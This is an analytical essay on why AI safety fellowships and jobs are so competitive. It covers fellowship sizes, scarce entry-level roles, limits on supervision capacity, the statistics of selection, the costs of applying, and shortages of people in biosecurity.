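Programmes for beginners lead to fewer jobs. Using an AI agent and then checking each case by hand, Kairos identified around 80 people who had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after any of its programmes. That is a small fraction of all participants, since SPAR's autumn 2025 round alone had 309. Kairos considers the count conservative, and it also works with university students, who may not want a full-time job yet. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that 80 per cent of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 will be hired, which would mean 1,600 to 2,000 new staff.

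AI companies' own fellowships may offer a more direct route to a job. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial summary of the programme, reports that over 40 per cent of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026 that runs until February 2027, so it has no results yet.

Few advertised jobs in AI safety are obviously meant for beginners. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) covers all 69 roles listed as open on 17 June 2026 in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. It classes 6 per cent of them, or about four, as open to people early in their careers, because the title contained a word such as "junior", "intern" or "fellow" or the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience. Some of the four may therefore be fellowships. Another 46 per cent of the roles had an explicitly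 senior title.

Only 11 of the 69 advertisements specified a minimum amount of experience, too few to establish a typical requirement. The median among those was four years. Nearly half the job titles gave no sign of seniority, and some of those roles may well suit a beginner. The compilers counted "Chief of Staff" as senior, but a commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) observed that a chief of staff sets strategy at some organisations and is essentially an administrative assistant at others. On the other hand, the snapshot misses jobs filled through personal networks, which are even harder for newcomers to get.

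The snapshot also covers a single day, while the number of fellows covers a year. If a typical post stays open for two months, 69 open posts at a time would mean about 400 a year at these eight organisations, roughly 25 of them clearly open to beginners. The whole field has more, since the snapshot leaves out employers without a public job feed. Anthropic, examined separately, had almost the same share of early-career roles, though most of its jobs aren't in safety.

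Fellows may also lack the skills or other qualifications that available jobs require. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, nearly half the positions at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information-security skills, yet very few programmes train people in AI security. Governance jobs can require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or residence in Washington or Brussels, none of which a fellow can easily acquire in three months.

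### Hundreds of applicants for generalist jobs

Several organisations now say that AI safety's main shortage is of generalists, not researchers. Kairos and Constellation drew on conversations with about 30 senior leaders in the field. They reported that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other jobs, they said, often attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the core requirements of general competence, a strong commitment to the mission and a good understanding of AI safety.

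The two organisations blame a lack of training. They count roughly seven fellowships for people outside research, with about 300 participants in 2026, against 2,000 to 2,500 in research fellowships. But they also estimate that a few hundred people work in non-research roles and a few thousand work as researchers, so the number of fellows per existing job is broadly similar for both groups. Many of the 300 are in Pathfinder, Kairos's programme for organisers of university groups, and most of those organisers still intend to become researchers.

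Kairos and Constellation had an interest in the diagnosis, since they announced a programme for generalists, the Generator Residency, in the same post. But they also had first-hand experience of hiring. Kairos has acted on its view, recently offering generalists a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Those are high salaries for a non-profit, although one employer's pay at one date can't show whether pay is rising.

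Many applicants see no sign of the shortage. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months trying to enter the field. She redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations without pay, took a course, sought career advice and went to conferences, where people told her that the field needed her skills. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract. A commenter with more than 20 years in communications, including work for AI safety organisations, hadn't seen the shortage either. Another commenter argued that nobody would have to work unpaid for months if demand for generalists were so high, and that people should at least say the field lacks *highly skilled* generalists.

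Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how an employer could say that in an advertisement. The word "senior" can deter talented young people, and "highly skilled" mostly selects for self-confidence. Asking trusted colleagues for names works better, but he acknowledged that it keeps him from hiring outside his circle.

The need for AI safety knowledge explains part of the gap. Kairos and Constellation accept that accountants and lawyers can usually do without it, but think programme managers need it to judge which projects are worth pursuing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* made a similar argument about field-building, saying there were "close to no pools" of experienced candidates outside the community. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no job title or professional network. Another commenter still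 called the claim astounding, since environmental, labour and social-justice movements have had organisers for decades, and suggested that AI safety employers may be looking in the wrong places, which would mean they are causing some of the shortage themselves.

Training places for generalists are as scarce as those for researchers. The Generator Residency brought 27 people to Berkeley for three months in summer 2026. Ochotnicka, an aspiring operations worker, repeated a rumour that it had received 6,000 applications. A correction, apparently from Kairos, put the number at about 1,500, which would still mean an acceptance rate of under 2 per cent. In May, BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, held an online panel on how generalists could get into AI safety. According to *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026), people the residency had recently rejected vented their frustration in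 the chat while the panellists explained how badly the field needed generalists.

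## Why organisations short of staff turn juniors away

Limited supervision capacity may explain why AI safety employers want more people but reject most juniors. The main evidence is 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS in the last quarter of 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He writes in his report that hiring is limited even when an organisation has the money, because growing too quickly can overwhelm its experienced staff.

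MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Teichman reports overall impressions and doesn't count how many interviewees held each view. He also spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research, so his findings on governance are weaker. MATS runs a fellowship itself, so it has a stake in the report's conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. The report ends with an invitation to donate to MATS's fellowship.

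The report updates *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 report for which yams, Jones and colleagues drew on 31 interviews. When a reader asked how well the earlier report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked. The earlier report does have some support from outside MATS. A commenter on it quoted an April 2024 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. The team called managers its most important hires and expected its growth to be "bottlenecked on management capacity".

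### Why employers rely on references

An employer with no supervision to spare has to hire people who can set their own direction and work alone from the start. It also has to avoid bad hires. If a senior researcher has time for two juniors and one of them needs constant help, at least half of that time is lost until the person improves or leaves.

Employers therefore prefer people they have worked with, or whom a trusted colleague has worked with and recommends. Teichman found that this first-hand knowledge of a candidate carries more weight than qualifications, interviews or even publications. Employers give little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

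Newcomers need a reference from an established researcher to get a job, but they have to work with one to get the reference. A fellowship is one way to earn that reference, since a mentor watches the fellow work for about three months. Much of the competition for jobs therefore takes place earlier, when people apply for fellowships. Someone who is rejected may be able to work alone but have no way to prove it.

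Training a junior takes hours that an understaffed employer lacks. This partly answers Nick's objection that an employer with 300 good applicants could hire an imperfect one and train them, but it doesn't explain why employers haven't trained more supervisors over the years. One possible reason is that an employer who spends two years training a researcher bears the whole cost, and another organisation may then hire them.

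Some rejections have causes other than a shortage of supervisors. Some larger organisations in Teichman's interviews had people free to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount. AI companies also need senior software engineers to build safety measures into their products, such as changes that reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can practise this outside the companies, which mostly fill such jobs with their own engineers. In governance, many technically strong candidates didn't know which government agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government.

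### A model of supervision capacity

Supervision limits how many places for juniors a field can open each year, and how quickly that number can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 300 supervisors, each with time for two juniors, and that each junior needs supervision for a year and a half. The field can support 600 juniors at once, so 400 places (600 divided by 1.5) open each year.

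An extra supervisor adds two places, or about 1.3 openings a year, while an extra applicant adds none, though they may be better than whoever would otherwise have got the job. Applications for MATS fellowships have been growing 1.8-fold each year, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*. If applications to the imaginary field grew that fast, it would need 240 new supervisors within a year to keep the same number of applicants per opening.

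It also takes years to train new supervisors. Suppose a junior works under supervision for 18 months, then independently for three years before managing anyone, and that one in ten gets that far. The 400 juniors who start in 2026 would then yield 40 supervisors in about 2031, enough for about 53 openings a year. Until then, the 2026 intake would use supervision without providing any. If more than 40 supervisors leave each year, the field's capacity to supervise will shrink even though it hires as many juniors as it can.

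The result depends heavily on how many juniors each supervisor takes. With three each there would be 600 openings a year, and with one each there would be 200. The cohort sizes in MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* imply about 1.2 fellows per mentor, but mentors may also manage staff at their own organisations. A senior researcher can usually take a third junior by doing less research, so a shortage of supervision depends partly on how much research employers choose to give up.

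### Why MATS rejects willing mentors

Experienced researchers seem to have some time for juniors, since MATS rejects most of those who volunteer as mentors. Kidd wrote that MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27 per cent of those who applied for winter 2026.

According to MATS, 87 people applied to mentor its winter 2024-25 cohort. They wanted about 223 fellows between them, but the cohort had 80 planned places. Twelve advisers from AI companies, safety non-profits, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted people rated 7 or higher, and added some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It accepted 38 of the 87, or 44 per cent. For the following cohort, 115 people applied, and a commenter counted 55 mentors on the MATS website, which would be an acceptance rate of 48 per cent.

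Some of the rejected volunteers may have been poor mentors or had weak research plans. But MATS set its cut-offs partly to fit the size of the cohort, so a larger programme would have accepted some of them. The area of research also seems to have mattered. MATS took 11 of the 18 volunteers who worked on oversight and control (keeping AI systems in check even if they misbehave), but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability.

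The 223 requests for 80 places also overstate the surplus. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS then gave more fellows to other mentors and turned to its waiting list, but still ended up with 77 fellows, three short of its target.

Money may have limited how many fellows MATS took. An old MATS fundraising appeal, written when a cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, put the cost at about $35,000 per fellow. At that rate, the 143 fellows whom mentors wanted beyond the planned 80 would have cost about $5 million. The cost per fellow has probably risen. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, on top of housing and office space. Donors have a great deal of money for AI safety, but Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that there are too few people to decide who should get it.

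MATS's job advertisement for a *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) lists funding, office space, housing and research-management capacity as the programme's constraints. Those constraints have evidently loosened, since MATS now takes about 300 fellows a year. The job also includes headhunting mentors, which presumably wouldn't be necessary if the people MATS most wants were already applying.

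The number of jobs available afterwards may also be a limit. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, applications from mentors have been growing 2.2-fold each year, while the number of researchers MATS has helped into work in the field has been growing only 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, mentor applications would have grown more than tenfold, while the number of working researchers would have only about doubled. Kidd therefore argues that the field needs more people to found organisations. Most MATS alumni find work in AI safety, though, so a lack of jobs probably affects people from less prestigious programmes more.

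MATS can have more mentors than it needs even when employers are short of managers, because mentoring a fellow demands much less than employing one. *What I like about MATS and Research Management* describes a default of one 30-minute meeting a week, although MATS now promises at least an hour. MATS handles pay and most other support, and a poor match ends after about three months. An employer has to manage the person every day, pay a salary and perhaps eventually dismiss them. The mentor figures show that many senior researchers are willing to give a newcomer an hour a week, but a junior employee needs far more time than that.

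### What AI tools do to junior jobs

Teichman's interviewees expected that, within two to five years, AI would reduce their organisations' need for juniors to do technical execution. AI agents can now write entire features of a program, but senior engineers use them much more effectively because they recognise badly designed code and can tell the agent how to improve it. Juniors often accept whatever the agent produces, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

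Research jobs may change in a similar way. MATS calls researchers who quickly run experiments on an existing agenda "Iterators", and those who create new research paradigms "Connectors". Technical employers mostly wanted Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. In the comments, Teichman added that AI companies were already looking for Iterators with exceptional research taste (good judgement about which questions to pursue).

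*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also predicts falling demand for juniors, but it draws largely on Teichman's interviews, so it adds little independent support.

Kairos's experience in 2026 suggests the opposite. It used to estimate that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact, long enough that it considered a major change of direction. It now estimates five to nine months and is putting more effort into university groups. The main reason it gives is urgency, as more people drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety.

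This estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants, and it supports the value of programmes that Kairos itself runs. It is a reason not to dismiss all juniors, but it is weak evidence of how many juniors employers want. Neither Kairos nor Teichman compared juniors and seniors doing the same work with the same tools, so the claim that AI favours experience is based on employers' impressions.

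AI could raise or lower the number of juniors each supervisor takes on. If supervisors handed experiments to AI agents and took one junior each instead of two, openings would fall from 400 to 200 a year. But if juniors could get help with routine problems from an AI model, each supervisor might manage three. Employers who stop hiring juniors also stop training their own future seniors, and may not feel the loss for several years.

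### Ways to supervise more people

Research managers can take over some of a mentor's or supervisor's work. In *About my job research manager*, a senior research manager at MATS describes meeting each fellow for about half an hour a week to check on progress and wellbeing, plan experiments and prepare for meetings with the mentor. In a MATS survey after the winter 2023-24 programme, the median mentor reported accomplishing 10 per cent more because of this help, and valued it at $3,000.

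If the same help let each supervisor in the model take 10 per cent more juniors, it would create 40 openings a year, the same number that 30 new supervisors would create. This assumption is optimistic, because the mentors said they had accomplished more, which could mean only that they had more time for their own research.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find, although it notes that a good one need not be a great researcher. In that respect, they are easier to recruit than senior scientists. MATS's *Research Manager* advertisement invites applications from experienced team managers, and *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance* advertised a part-time role in 2026 for early- to mid-career researchers. Research managers also need supervision. The senior research manager at MATS now supervises colleagues,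 so looks after half as many fellows as before.

Mid-career recruits could shorten the delay in training supervisors. If an experienced engineer could supervise others after one year in the field, someone hired in 2026 would create openings from 2027 instead of 2031. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends choosing such people by their track record and inviting them to a short workshop. Those who want to switch would then get a grant and an introduction to possible co-founders or advisers. The inspiration is Praxis, a two-day event whose organisers invited champion debaters without an application process.

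The proposal assumes that a week of reading and a weekend workshop can teach experienced people enough about AI safety. A commenter doubted this, except perhaps for operations staff, and argued that a difficult route into the field usefully selects for commitment. The proposal reports no results from Praxis except that the organisers are helping interested participants apply for positions. Winning debates is also poor evidence that someone can manage researchers. Mid-career recruitment looks more promising when people in other fields already have the missing skill, as do engineers who have spent years working on large commercial codebases.

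Trials would help newcomers who have no references, but Teichman's interviewees disagreed about how long trials should last. Some found three-month fellowships too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Only three such trials fit into a 12-week fellowship, so the rest of the gain would have to come from assessing more people at once.

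Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, selects fellows in two stages. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 candidates would spend five weeks in an online programme, and a subset would continue to the full fellowship. This lets more people show what they can do than an application form would. But such trials take up supervisors' time and create no new jobs, and people who can't leave work for several weeks may be unable to take part.

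Structured references would take less time. Interviewees suggested that every fellow leave with a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Data from MATS give this idea only limited support. References from AI safety organisations were the type most closely linked to selection, but they predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly, and most of their predictive value overlapped with that of other information in the application.

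A form with separate scores may also provide less detail than it appears to, since MATS mentors' existing ratings mostly reflect one overall impression. If employers began using the evaluations to decide whom to hire, mentors would have a reason to inflate them, as professors apparently do. The evaluations would not help applicants who had not got into a fellowship.

Kairos runs the largest of these efforts and has received $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Some of its plans could increase supervision capacity. It will hire research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors, run workshops for mid-career people, and open an incubator for new organisations in early 2027. Other plans, such as starting more university groups, will mainly bring in more juniors. The announcement doesn't break down the funding by plan, so it is hard to tell whether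 the grant will shorten or lengthen the queue overall.

Kairos itself faces the same problem. It grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 and wants 18 by the end of the year. One commenter warned that growing too fast could leave its leaders with an organisation they don't know how to run. Five of the ten jobs it is advertising are for heads of teams or programmes, with base salaries about a third higher than those for generalists.

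## What one more applicant adds

If the available supervision fixes the number of places, one more applicant doesn't add a place, and a newcomer who gets in displaces someone else. The field gains only the difference between what the two would do with the place, plus the value of what the displaced person does instead, minus the value of what the newcomer gave up.

Suppose a new fellow would do 10 units of useful work, and the person they displace would have done 9. The fellowship gains only 1 unit. If the displaced person then does safety work worth 3 units at a university, and the new fellow gave up work worth 2, the total gain is 2 units (1 + 3 − 2).

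Someone who loses a MATS place to a newcomer may take a Pivotal place from a weaker applicant, who may then displace someone at another programme. If all places are full and equally useful, the newcomer in effect replaces whoever ends up without a place. That person is probably weaker than the one MATS turned away, so the field gains more than MATS does. A newcomer good enough to fill a place that a fellowship would otherwise have left empty displaces nobody.

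80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) points out that even a fully replaceable person can do good by taking a job, because the runner-up is then free to do something else. But applicants can't tell how much good the runner-up will do elsewhere. According to *Hiring avoid the candidate bystander effect*, a leading candidate can't know how far ahead they are, or whether the runner-up will run out of savings or start working to make AI more powerful. Employers at least know how the candidates scored, so it makes little sense for an applicant to withdraw in favour of an unknown rival.

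### How much a larger pool improves the intake

A standard formula from personnel selection gives the benefit of choosing among applicants:

average gain in quality = selection validity × selection intensity

Validity is the correlation between scores and later performance. Selection intensity is how far the average successful applicant's score lies above the average for all applicants, in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of spread; on a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The formula gives the improvement over picking people at random, also in standard deviations.

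If a programme has 100 places and 2,000 applicants, it admits the top 5 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, the average fellow scores 2.06 standard deviations above the average applicant. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.5, the average fellow performs 1.03 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If the pool doubles to 4,000, the programme admits the top 2.5 per cent, and the advantage in scores rises to 2.34 standard deviations and in performance to 1.17. Doubling the pool therefore improves the average fellow's performance by 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

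A validity of 0.5 means scores explain a quarter of the variation in performance, about the most that MATS thinks its application data can explain. With a validity of 0.2, doubling the pool would raise the average fellow's performance by only 0.06 standard deviations.

Each extra applicant adds very little. The first of the 2,000 newcomers, if typical of the pool, has a 5 per cent chance of a place. Successful applicants score 0.42 standard deviations above the cut-off on average, so at a validity of 0.5 the newcomer, if admitted, would outperform the last person admitted by about 0.21 standard deviations. Multiplying that by 5 per cent gives an expected gain of 0.01 standard deviations in one fellow's performance. Once there are 4,000 applicants, another one adds less than half as much.

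The result is very different if newcomers don't resemble existing applicants. Someone from a group whose scores average one standard deviation higher would have a 26 per cent chance of passing the original cut-off, compared with 0.4 per cent for someone from a group that averages one standard deviation lower. Persuading one person from the stronger group to apply therefore produces as many successful applicants as persuading about 60 from the weaker one. MATS likewise concludes from its data that the applicant pool limits the quality of its fellows more than the scoring method does. If weak applications are growing faster than strong ones, as Kairos found, the formula overestimates what the recent surge adds.

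### The case for a wide search

These calculations assume that performance follows a bell curve, on which nobody is vastly better than everyone else. If a few researchers produce most of the value, finding one more of them could justify thousands of wasted applications.

80,000 Hours simulated random applicant pools of different sizes. When ability followed a bell curve, the gap between the best and second-best applicant shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations as the pool grew. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, which is skewed like incomes, the gap widened, so the best applicant became harder to replace.

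An employer hiring ten people at once told 80,000 Hours that it struggled to choose between similar candidates. The simulation also explains this, because the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. In a fellowship with 120 places, someone near the cut-off adds almost nothing. But an exceptional applicant may add a great deal, because they displace the last person admitted rather than the second best.

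A Pareto distribution further strengthens the case for a wide search. Its exponent determines how quickly high performers become rare. With an exponent of 2, the number of people who can reach a given level of output falls to a quarter when that level doubles, and with an exponent of 3 it falls to an eighth. Doubling the pool then multiplies the expected output of the best applicant by the square root of two (a rise of about 41 per cent) if the exponent is 2, and by the cube root of two (about 26 per cent) if it is 3. If the programme could identify the best applicants perfectly, the average output of its fellows would rise by the same percentages.

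*My notes on searching for outliers*, a summary of an article by Ben Kuhn, concludes that when outcomes are this unequal, a selector should look at many candidates and filter for "maybe amazing" rather than "probably good".

### How unequal researchers are

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, counted papers by 490,185 researchers in the top five journals of 54 academic fields over nine and a half years. A Pareto distribution fitted the counts better than a bell curve in every field. In agriculture, 460 of the 25,006 authors had ten or more papers, while a bell curve predicted about 35.

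Fitting the data better than a bell curve doesn't prove that the Pareto distribution is right. The sample contains only people who had published in one of these journals at least once, so it mixes PhD students who soon left research with professors who published throughout their careers. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argue in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme inequality may come from how performance was measured.

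Aguinis later helped revise the finding. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared how well seven distributions fitted 229 samples of workers, from film directors to bank tellers. In 75 per cent of the samples, the best fit was a distribution with an exponential tail, in which extreme performers are rarer than under a pure Pareto distribution. *Gender Productivity Gap Among Star Performers in STEM and Other Scientific Fields* (Aguinis, Ji and Joo) reached a similar result for researchers in mathematics, genetics and psychology.

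The most useful review for hiring is *How much does performance differ between people* (Daniel and Todd, 2021). It reports that the most-cited 1 per cent of scientists with long careers receive about 7 per cent of all citations, and that the most prolific 1 per cent write 4 per cent of the papers. Scientists therefore differ in performance, but much less than start-ups do. Among start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator, the top 1 per cent account for more than four-fifths of the total value.

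For comparison, Daniel and Todd say that the top 1 per cent of cooks produce 3.7 per cent of all cooks' output. This seems to be twice the correct figure, since the spread they report for cooks implies a share of about 1.8 per cent. A share of 3.7 per cent would make those cooks 3.7 times as productive as the average, but another of their tables puts even the best cook in 10,000 at 2.2 times the median. The distribution of scientists' output therefore differs more from that of ordinary workers than their comparison suggests.

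The table shows what each distribution would imply if the programme can recognise the best applicant. The last column gives the rise in the best applicant's expected output when the pool grows from 1,000 to 2,000 applicants.

| Distribution of output | Share produced by the top 1% | Rise in the expected best |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10% | 41% |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 4.6% | 26% |
| Log-normal, matched to scientists' citations | 7.2% | 18% |
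| Exponential | 5.6% | 9% |
| Bell curve, matched to cooks' output | 1.8% | 3% |

The evidence on scientists fits the middle rows, which show a rise of 9 to 18 per cent, better than the top row, which shows 41 per cent. The smaller rise would still be worth having if the best researcher's work matters a great deal.

Citations probably exaggerate the differences as well. In the comments on *How much does performance differ between people*, one reader argued that research is a winner-takes-most market, in which everyone cites the same paper even if the next best is nearly as good. Another wrote that if a programme funds someone slightly below the best, that person's work is probably not much worse, and the best person may end up using that work. Daniel replied that anyone trying to do good should care about results, whatever mix of talent and luck produced them. That is fair when looking back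 at a career, but a selection committee has to choose using only what it can see beforehand.

### Whether selectors can recognise them

Daniel and Todd examine this using a model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to the careers of 2,887 physicists. In the model, a paper's citations are the product of its author's ability and luck. Luck matters more for any single paper, but it largely averages out over a career, so ability explains most of the difference between scientists. Estimates of ability from a scientist's first 20 or 50 papers predict later citations reasonably well.

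Few applicants to a junior fellowship have written 20 papers. Ability in the model is also less unequal than citations, because the most-cited scientists combine high ability with many papers and good luck. The top 1 per cent of scientists have only 3.1 per cent of total ability. A selector who could measure ability perfectly would still miss much of what makes the most-cited scientists stand out.

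Some early signals predict later success. Daniel and Todd cite a study of competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in which each extra point was associated with 4.5 per cent more citations later. At that rate, a ten-point lead would correspond to about 55 per cent more citations. One commenter on their post cited a public programme in Canada that rates inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55 per cent succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. Another reader thought the raters could pick out the top 2 per cent but could barely distinguish among the next 18 per cent.

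Daniel and Todd became slightly less confident that predictable differences in performance are extreme across many jobs, but they still think large differences are common in complex work. In *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), 80,000 Hours likewise guesses that future output will be very unequal in some important fields, but usually less unequal than past results suggest.

When selection is noisy, a larger pool can hurt the exceptional applicants a wide search is meant to find. In the earlier example of a programme with 100 places and a validity of 0.5, an applicant whose true ability is three standard deviations above average, about one person in 740, has a 43 per cent chance of a place if 2,000 people apply. With 4,000 applicants, the cut-off is higher and the chance falls to 30 per cent. If the newcomers include as many exceptional people as the original pool did, the programme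 still admits about 37 per cent more of them than before. But if all the exceptional people had already applied, the programme admits fewer of them.

Nobody has measured how many exceptional people would apply without encouragement. They may be the most likely to have read about AI safety and to know someone in the field. But 80,000 Hours has often found that the best candidates need strong encouragement, because they are busy with other projects or underrate themselves. This supports approaching particular people more than it supports advertising to everyone.

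The mentor may also matter more than the fellow. If a fellow's results come mainly from the mentor's ideas and advice, whoever gets the place will produce much the same work, and a newcomer who displaces another applicant will add almost nothing. O'Boyle and Aguinis attribute performance to personal characteristics, the context of work and the interaction between them. That interaction could also increase the difference an exceptional fellow makes, if exceptional fellows benefit more than others from a good mentor. The MATS ratings can't separate these effects, because each fellow works on one project and nobody sees how the runner-up would have done in the same place.

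### What applications cost

One applicant, yeedrag, recorded the time spent applying to seven programmes. The MATS application took 22 hours, 13 of them on forms for particular mentors' streams. Astra took 17.5 hours, including a five-hour research exercise, while SPAR took nine and ERA three and a half. All seven applications took about 60 hours and led to three offers. A second application usually takes less time than the first, since many programmes ask similar questions, and MATS and Astra accept the same coding test and references.

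If each of the 2,203 applicants to MATS in summer 2026 spent an hour and a half on the form, and those who got further spent as long as yeedrag on the later stages, applicants spent about 15,000 hours in total competing for 126 offers. That is around 120 hours per offer, or three weeks of full-time work, for a fellowship that lasts 10 to 12 weeks. The true figure is probably lower, because yeedrag seems to have been unusually thorough.

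Applications also take up programmes' time. Language models do the early screening at MATS, but SPAR's mentors read applications themselves. At ten minutes each, the 249 applications for SPAR's most popular project would take a full working week to read. Extra applicants can therefore use up mentoring time, which the field is short of. 80,000 Hours tries out its own candidates before hiring them, which takes days of work on both sides. It advises people to consider far fewer jobs when applying takes a substantial fraction of the time they would spend in the job.

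Harm to morale is harder to measure. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes how its author began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025, spent about seven months mainly on applications and found it discouraging. It argues that repeated applying teaches people to look competent instead of becoming so. Results at MATS give this some support. Returning applicants do better than first-timers, but mostly because they pass the early stages more often. According to MATS, the difference is much smaller among people who reach the mentors. Returning applicants may have learned how to fill in the form, or those who came back may have been stronger from the start.

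One suggestion in the comments on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* would reduce most of these burdens. Programmes could start with a form that takes under 15 minutes and doesn't ask for a CV, and tell people how many applied last time. They could also say plainly whether they would ever take someone without the preferred experience or the right visa, because the applicants least likely to get in currently often know the least about their chances.

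### Pivotal's calculator

Pivotal worried that low acceptance rates would put off good applicants and published a simple calculator to help them decide. Its logic comes down to this:

expected value = chance of a place × (pay + intangible value − income given up) + £10 − cost of the time spent applying

Intangible value covers career benefits and the good the applicant expects to do. The £10 is a nominal amount for what people learn by applying.

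In one of Pivotal's examples, a student thinks they have a 2 per cent chance of getting a fellowship, below the base rate of about 3.5 per cent. The fellowship pays £7,500, the student puts its intangible value at £8,000, and they would give up £3,000 from a part-time job, so a place is worth £12,500 to them. A 2 per cent chance of that is worth £250. Applying takes four hours, which they value at £20 an hour, so the application is worth £170 after costs. It would break even at a chance of about 0.6 per cent.

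An early-career professional with a 10 per cent chance of acceptance does worse. Someone who would give up £16,000 in salary, values the intangibles at £10,000 and spends three hours applying, at £60 an hour, loses £20 on average. If the application took two hours, they would gain £40 on average. One hour makes this difference because a well-paid professional gains so little from the fellowship itself.

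The calculator estimates whether applying is worthwhile for the applicant. Pivotal tells readers that applying reduces other people's chances slightly but increases their own a lot. When the number of places is fixed and all will be filled, those small reductions add up to exactly the applicant's gain. Suppose the student's £8,000 represents only the good they would do, and the person they displace would have done 90 per cent as much. Giving the student the place then adds £800 of good. At a 2 per cent chance, that is an expected gain of £16 for £80 worth of the student's time, before counting what the displaced person does next. The student can still be right to apply for the pay and career benefits, but they would be wrong to count the full £8,000 as their contribution to the field.

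A demotivated applicant mentioned in Pivotal's post replied with a stronger case for not applying. Many people already make as many applications as they have energy for, so applying to one more programme means skipping another. Chances are probably very uneven, with a minority of strong candidates and a majority who have almost no chance. MATS's scores show this pattern. Most programmes give no feedback, so people also learn more by applying where they are likely to get an interview.

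Pivotal answered that most applicants aren't at the limit of their energy, and that what they would do during the fellowship matters far more than a few hours of applying. It suggested that people who hate applying put a higher price on their time, perhaps £200 an hour. At that rate, the student's gain of £180 becomes a loss of £540, so the result depends heavily on a number that people can only guess. Pivotal also advised people to apply if they got "Don't Apply" and it felt wrong, and to trust the numbers if they got "Apply" and felt unsure. An applicant who follows both rules will nearly always apply, and even the critic ended up thinking they might apply.

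### Useful work without a place

Rejected applicants can still contribute, so less is lost when one applicant displaces another. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises people with savings to find out who is already working on the problem they care about and offer specific help, such as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website. A supporter of the post described handing over the organisation that runs the resources on aisafety.com to Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had been helping competently for some time and went on to improve it a great deal.

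Success stories like this are weak evidence of the usual result. Marais's free web design, for instance, had not led to a paid contract. Unpaid work also takes up scarce supervision, since someone at the organisation has to explain the task and check the result. For this reason, the post advises volunteers to do as much of the thinking as they can before getting in touch.

Many people can't afford to work unpaid. Commenters pointed out that this includes applicants with children, student debt or no family support, and some reported seeing people under pressure to leave jobs or degrees to prove their commitment. One recommended having enough savings to last at least six months beyond the planned period of unpaid work. Another suggested keeping an ordinary job and giving the field a few hours a week.

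The kind of work also matters. A person can publish an experiment or improve a website without anyone's permission, but policy work usually depends on contacts and credentials, and a commenter warned that an inexperienced lobbyist can do real harm. The field therefore loses less when the displaced applicant is a programmer with savings than when it is someone who wants to work in government and needs a salary.

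## Biosecurity: reported shortages and crowded junior roles

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder behind Kairos's $50 million, says biosecurity badly needs more people. Chris Bakerlee, of its biosecurity team, estimates that about 160 people worldwide work full-time on biological threats that could wipe out humanity. Pivotal cites his estimate in *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, and adds that perhaps fewer than 30 people work on defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as masks, clean air and early detection. Pivotal's support for the claim is not independent, because Coefficient Giving has recommended a grant for its fellowship, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter on global catastrophic biological risks.

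Bakerlee compares his 160 people with more than 200 AI safety organisations. The two counts use different units, but AI safety is clearly the larger field. Kairos and Constellation estimate that it has a few thousand researchers. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey, of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, writes that biosecurity is now probably neglected relative to AI safety "on the margin", and asks organisations that train AI safety researchers to add biosecurity programmes.

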